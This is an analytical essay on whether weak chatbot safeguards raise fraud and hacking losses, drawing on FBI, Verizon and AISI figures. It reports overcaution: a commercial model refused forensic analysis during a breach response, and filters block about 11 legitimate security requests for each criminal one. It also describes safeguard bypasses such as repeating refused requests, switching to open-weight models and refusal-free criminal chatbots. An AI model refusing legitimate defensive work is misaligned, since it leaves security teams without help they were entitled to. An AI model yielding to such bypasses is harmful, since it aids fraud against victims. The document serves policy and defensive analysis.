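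Cashing out is difficult for reasons unrelated to writing. Lighthouse's customers try to add a victim's card to a digital wallet on a phone they control. The victim's bank then sends the victim a code that generally expires within minutes, so someone has to be on duty to use it. The loose network of groups around Lighthouse claims to have more than 300 "front desk staff" worldwide. Hughes and colleagues identify administration, cashing out and customer management as the work that most often keeps criminal businesses from growing.

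RaccoonO365's prices show how little the message contributes to the cost. A 30-day subscription cost $355 and let a customer enter up to 9,000 addresses a day, or 270,000 in total, at about 0.13 cents each. Judging by the German university trial, replacing the service's own email with a chatbot's generic one would probably have changed little. A personalized email for each address might have more than doubled the clicks, but at the three cents per email that the researchers paid, 270,000 of them would have cost $8,100, almost 23 times the subscription. AI models may have become cheaper since then. The fraudster would also need developer access or an open-weight model, because nobody could produce that many emails by typing into an ordinary chat window.

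Phishing kits, however, are of almost no use for scams that depend on long conversations, such as romance scams and fake investment schemes. This helps explain why workers in the scam compounds turned to ChatGPT.

Criminals also kept renting phishing services after chatbots became widely available. Claessens (2026), in *Les autorités allemandes font tomber Kratos*, reports that one such service, Kratos, had more than 1,800 customers and supported about 15,000 campaigns a month before German and American authorities shut down its central systems. Ahmed (2026), in *Microsoft Seizes YAM Store and Phishing Kit Domains*, reports that a group of related services enabled more than a billion malicious messages between January and October 2026. If a chatbot could replace such a service, its customers would have had little reason to keep paying for it.

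### What a chatbot offers that a kit doesn't

A phishing kit has no safety features to bypass, but its buyer has to find it among criminals. The kit RaccoonO365, for example, was sold by subscription through a private Telegram channel with 845 members. Some sellers may also cheat buyers by secretly passing on the passwords they steal. Anyone can legally open a ChatGPT account in a few minutes, and OpenAI won't cheat a fraudster in this way. Easier access could matter most to people with no criminal contacts, who might ask a chatbot for a scam email without ever looking for a kit.

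A kit also imitates only the companies its author chose, in the languages its author included. A chatbot can rewrite a message for a different bank, country or victim within seconds, and revise it if the fraudster doesn't like the result. This may also make fraud harder to detect. Ousat and colleagues argue that heavy reuse of code makes many kits predictable and therefore easier to find. Hughes and colleagues expect AI-generated text and websites to weaken defenses that look for such repetition, though defenders can still detect a campaign from its fake page or sending server.

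A fraudster who uses a consumer chatbot has to deal with refusals and with a company that keeps records and looks for abuse. Criminal services keep records too. Their operators don't want to report customers, but police can seize the records, as customers of the phishing service LabHost discovered. An AI company might notice the fraud sooner, but a LabHost account might be more useful to the police in court, because a paid membership in a phishing service is very hard to explain innocently. Asking a chatbot for a polite payment reminder is much weaker evidence of a crime.

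Some criminals can now buy attack tools and AI together. RaccoonO365 had begun advertising an AI add-on before Microsoft seized its websites. *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026) describes EvilTokens as a do-it-yourself kit for attacking Outlook email accounts. It used AI to read through a victim's inbox and suggest the most profitable fraud. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that the kit cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month, a total of $7,500 for the first 12 months. The monthly fee was 38 times the $12.99 that Kriminal charged for a chatbot without refusals. If customers paid these prices, they valued access to other people's inboxes, and help profiting from it, far more than an unrestricted chatbot.

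## Whether easier bypassing leads to more crime

Criminals presumably wouldn't pay for AI tools they thought were useless. But this doesn't mean they would commit fewer crimes if ChatGPT and Claude were harder to bypass. The claim that weak safeguards increase crime has four steps:

1. Chatbot safeguards are easy to bypass.
2. As a result, more criminals use chatbots, or they use them for more of their work.
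3. These criminals carry out more attacks, or better ones.
4. Victims lose more money.

The evidence for step 1 is strong for scam emails and weaker for well-defended subjects such as biology. For step 2, prompt logs, company reports and accounts from former scam workers show that criminals use chatbots, but much of this use is translation and other work that looks ordinary and needs no bypass. Experiments on step 3 have had mixed results. At the German university, generic AI-written emails did no better than an existing template, while personalized ones drew more clicks. The evidence for step 4 comes mainly from crime statistics.

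### The FBI's figures

The FBI's complaint center received 1,008,597 reports of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Losses were 26% higher than in 2024, and fraud accounted for about 85% of them.

For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. These shares varied a lot by type of crime.

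| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
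| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |

The true AI-related share could be much higher, because recipients of a well-written message usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realize how much AI was involved. But the count also includes cloned voices and fake videos of celebrities, which people generally make with tools other than chatbots, and some victims may suspect AI where there was none.

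Even a perfect count of AI-related losses wouldn't show how much money people lost because of bypasses. That would also require knowing how often the AI tool was a chatbot with safeguards, how often the criminal had to bypass them, and how often the crime would have failed without the bypass. If each were true half the time, bypasses would account for an eighth of the $893 million, or about $112 million, which is 0.5% of all reported losses. If victims had also recognized only a tenth of the AI-related losses, the share would be about 5%. These fractions are invented, and changing any of them would change the result a lot.

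It is also hard to see the effect of chatbots in the long-term trend in reported losses. Losses grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or by about 57% a year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that period. From 2022 to 2025 they grew by about 27% a year, although the average annual increase in dollars was slightly larger than before ($3.5 billion, compared with $3.1 billion). Neither measure isolates the effect of chatbots, since much else changed over these years. For instance, complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for more than half of all losses in 2025.

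Phishing complaints to the FBI fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025, from 298,878 to 191,561, while the losses reported with them rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. Over the same two years, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. A change in how people fill in the complaint form, or in how the FBI sorts the answers, seems more likely than a 17-fold rise in phishing of older people alongside a large fall for everyone else. The figures are therefore weak evidence that scammers now send fewer but more convincing messages.

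More attacks don't always mean larger losses. Ransomware complaints rose from 2,825 in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, while reported losses fell from $59.6 million to $32.3 million. The FBI warns that its figure for ransomware losses is artificially low, because it usually leaves out lost business and some victims report no amount.

### Data breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has better evidence on step 3, at least for attacks on organizations. Verizon, which sells security services, analyzed more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches from November 2024 through October 2025 and compared them with Anthropic's data on 793 users it had caught misusing Claude, apparently much the same group that Guru and colleagues studied.

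Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for getting into a network that these users sought help with. A year earlier, Verizon had also found that the use of AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. Yet the share of breaches that began with phishing has "barely moved over the past few years". Verizon suggests that AI may improve the English of less experienced groups without making their emails succeed more often.

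This is the most direct evidence that criminals' use of AI can grow without a matching change in results. But phishing's constant share of breaches doesn't rule out growth, because if every kind of breach became 50% more common, phishing would cause 50% more breaches and its share would stay the same. Verizon can't easily check this, since the number of breaches in its data also depends on which organizations contribute to it. Its analysis also excludes fraud against individuals, where a chatbot's help with writing may matter most.

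Verizon also looked at whether Claude had given attackers unusual abilities. For the median technique, it found 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools that already did the same thing. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques appeared in only one known tool or none. So the attackers mostly used AI for work that existing software could do. Some of them may not have been able to find and operate that software, though, and Verizon thinks AI helps less skilled attackers carry out well-known techniques.

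Attackers exploited software flaws in 32% of breaches, up from 18% in the previous year's report. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) describes this kind of attack as the leading way into organizations "in an AI world", but the figures include attacks by people who used no AI. Organizations had also become slower to repair flaws. They fully fixed 26% of the most critical ones in 2025, compared with 38% the year before, and the typical organization had 50% more of them to fix. These changes could explain much of the increase without AI.

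More recently, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September, affecting organizations in several sectors. Three weeks earlier, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), officials had said that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, even though software companies were finding and fixing far more of them.

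The two statements are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks can become more common as existing attackers start using AI, even if the total number of attacks hardly changes. The NCSC also says that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. In its view, AI changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks. Those changes still matter to companies that used to be too much trouble to attack.

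### The labor of persuasion

In their 2023 essay *LLMs and Phishing*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued that experiments on whether people click on emails written by chatbots miss the main danger. They wrote that scammers have never been short of replies, but are limited by the work of persuading the people who reply to send money, which can take weeks or months.

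Their argument builds on the researcher Cormac Herley's 2012 explanation of why emails from supposed Nigerian princes are so absurd. An obvious scam puts off skeptical people, who would waste the scammer's time by backing out when asked for money. If a chatbot handles the conversation, these people take up little of the scammer's time. They become worth pursuing even though they will probably back out, so the first message can be more plausible.

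The effect could be large. Suppose a conversation takes ten hours of work at $3 an hour, and a successful scam brings in $2,000. Only people with at least a 1.5% chance of paying are then worth pursuing. If a chatbot cuts the work to one hour, that threshold falls to 0.15%.

But when a chatbot removes one bottleneck, other tasks still limit how many victims a criminal can handle. A scammer who spends eight hours per victim on conversation and two on collecting and hiding the money could handle at most five times as many victims if the chatbot took over the whole conversation, and about 67% more if it took over half. Hughes and colleagues' model of criminal innovation includes such bottlenecks, along with defenders and saturation, the point at which competition stops further growth. Romance scammers on the forums already complained that too many rivals were pursuing the same people.

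If Schneier and Raghavan are right, the number of victims should rise, and the average loss might fall as scammers pursue less promising people. The FBI's figures for cryptocurrency investment fraud fit this. Complaints rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by only 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%, to roughly $117,000. Other figures fit less well. The average loss for all investment fraud rose from about $115,000 in 2023 to $137,000 in 2024 before falling to $119,000 in 2025, and the average for romance scams rose in both years. Complaints about small losses could also have increased because more people had heard of the complaint center.

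Criminals hadn't replaced their human workers by 2025. The FBI still attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion that year, largely to groups that use forced labor in Southeast Asia. Such labor is cheap, so these groups have less incentive to automate than a scammer working alone.

The bottleneck argument may therefore be correct but provide little evidence about whether bypasses increase crime. If chatbots increase fraud mainly by translating and answering victims' messages, stronger refusals won't reduce it. Account monitoring might, because it examines many requests together.

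A chatbot can recognize fraud more easily when a fraudster leaves the whole conversation to it, because the fraudster then generally has to explain the scheme and what the victim should do. In Squire's test with the free furniture, one of the ten models refused in all 120 conversations because of such instructions. Most of the others complied, so this advantage is largely unused. Still, safeguards are more likely to stop a fraudster from running a thousand conversations at once than to stop a worker who wants help with one reply.

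### Switching to another model

If ChatGPT refuses to help a criminal, they can use an open-weight model instead. If switching is easy enough, stronger safeguards on commercial chatbots would only change which model the criminal uses. The NCSC links the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models", though it also mentions people who illegally resell access to commercial models. One of the attackers in Talos's logs switched to an open-weight model after arguing at length with a model that kept refusing.

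*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best commercial ones at hacking. That gap is what an attacker would lose by switching to an open-weight model. It was six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The study compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier commercial ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best commercial models released four months before it. It was almost seven months behind on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

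The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek figure is partly misleading, because that model got less far than the others. But on tasks that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a request, but AISI got past this by repeating it a few times.

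These prices are for using a model on someone else's servers. A criminal who wants full privacy must either accept the hardware costs and weaker answers that forum users complained about or rent a server. The criminal also needs software that lets the model carry out an attack, though the NCSC says such software is now widely available.

The gap hardly matters for scam emails, which don't need the newest model. A fraudster whose laptop can run only a small, weak model can rent a larger one cheaply. For hacking, the gap gives defenders a few months' head start in using the best models to find and repair weaknesses.

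People also won't necessarily use an alternative just because it exists. After the FBI seized booter websites, for example, the replacements attracted far fewer visitors. Suppose stronger refusals turned away 60 of every 100 criminals who use a commercial chatbot. If 42 of them switched to an open-weight model that was 80% as useful and the other 18 gave up on AI, criminals as a group would lose about 26% of the help they had been getting, less than half of the 60% that the number turned away would suggest.

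### What tighter safeguards would cost

Forum evidence suggests that refusals discourage some novices. Hughes and colleagues give another reason not to expect a large effect. Beginners learn cybercrime largely from other people, and they value the company and belonging as well as the knowledge. They can still get that company and belonging when a chatbot refuses to help.

Tighter safeguards would also block more legitimate requests. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for security help comes from a criminal, and a filter blocks 90% of criminal requests and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 criminal ones and 9,990 legitimate ones, or about 11 legitimate requests for each criminal one. Some of the criminals would then rephrase the request or switch to another model.

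Talos reports that during a break-in at the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main commercial model refused to analyze forensic data, which delayed the response. Talos calls this kind of setback a "safety penalty" and argues that it gives attackers an advantage over security teams, because attackers can use models without restrictions.

Talos's own evidence only partly supports this. The attackers in its logs mostly used the same kinds of commercial product that refuse defenders' requests. Defenders can also switch models, and Talos advises companies to keep an unrestricted model of their own for requests the commercial one refuses. A security team that has done this would lose little time, so refusals mainly delay teams that haven't. Talos also tells companies to measure how often models refuse their work, which suggests that many don't know.

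Defenders face other constraints besides refusals. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an NCSC official thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

Verification programs are one way to reduce the burden that safeguards place on legitimate security professionals. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic blocks all users of its most capable models from clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, and allows only verified defenders to do riskier dual-use work. Anthropic can therefore tighten the rules for unverified users without tightening them for everyone, but this also gives criminals a reason to steal verified accounts.

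Identity checks for all users would address a different problem, which is how easily banned criminals can open new accounts. But the checks would burden a huge number of honest people and wouldn't stop the trade in stolen accounts. They would also give users who value privacy, including criminals, another reason to move to open-weight models.

A company can also hold back its strongest model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies the hacking abilities of its most capable model before releasing it widely, so that it can design safeguards first. Criminals without access to the model can't bypass its safeguards, so the company avoids the problem of judging each request. Restricted release doesn't reduce scam emails, though, and defenders without early access have to wait too. The protection is also temporary if open-weight models catch up within months.

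Making AI companies liable for some of the losses would give them a stronger financial reason to invest in safeguards, whereas competition currently rewards the company that refuses least. But it would be hard to prove that the chatbot caused the loss. A victim might have to show that a particular chatbot wrote the message, that it should have refused, and that the fraudster wouldn't have managed without it. The same gaps in evidence make the crime statistics hard to interpret, though a single case with a complete prompt log would be easier to judge than a national total. Liability for every email that turned out to be fraudulent would avoid most of these questions, but it would push companies to refuse ordinary business letters. A narrower rule could cover cases where the user had openly stated a criminal purpose or the company had ignored clear warnings about an account.

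### The December 2026 network test

How useful a bypass is depends on what the model behind the safeguards can do, and models have quickly become more capable. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had completed a much harder simulation, on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

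GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The extortionist in Anthropic's 2025 report demanded ransoms of at least $75,000, and one ransom of that size would pay for 446 attempts at the median cost.

The test was easier in some ways than a real attack, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what those safeguards now have to prevent, not what a customer could do with the public version. Criminals could already write scam emails, so a bypass that helps with those adds little, but one that let them carry out an attack like this could make them much more capable.

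Such a bypass would also be harder to use. A fraudster needs a chatbot to comply once, while someone attacking a network needs it to comply for hours, during which the company can intervene. If the company had a 20% chance each hour of noticing and closing the account, an attack as long as Astra's fastest run would have about a 31% chance of finishing. The real chance is unknown, and the attackers in the recovered logs often worked for a long time without interruption.

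Safeguards on OpenAI's models can't keep this ability from criminals permanently. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, and if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them will match it between January and April 2027. AISI warned before these tests that the gap it had measured might not hold for the latest jumps in ability, so catching up could take longer.
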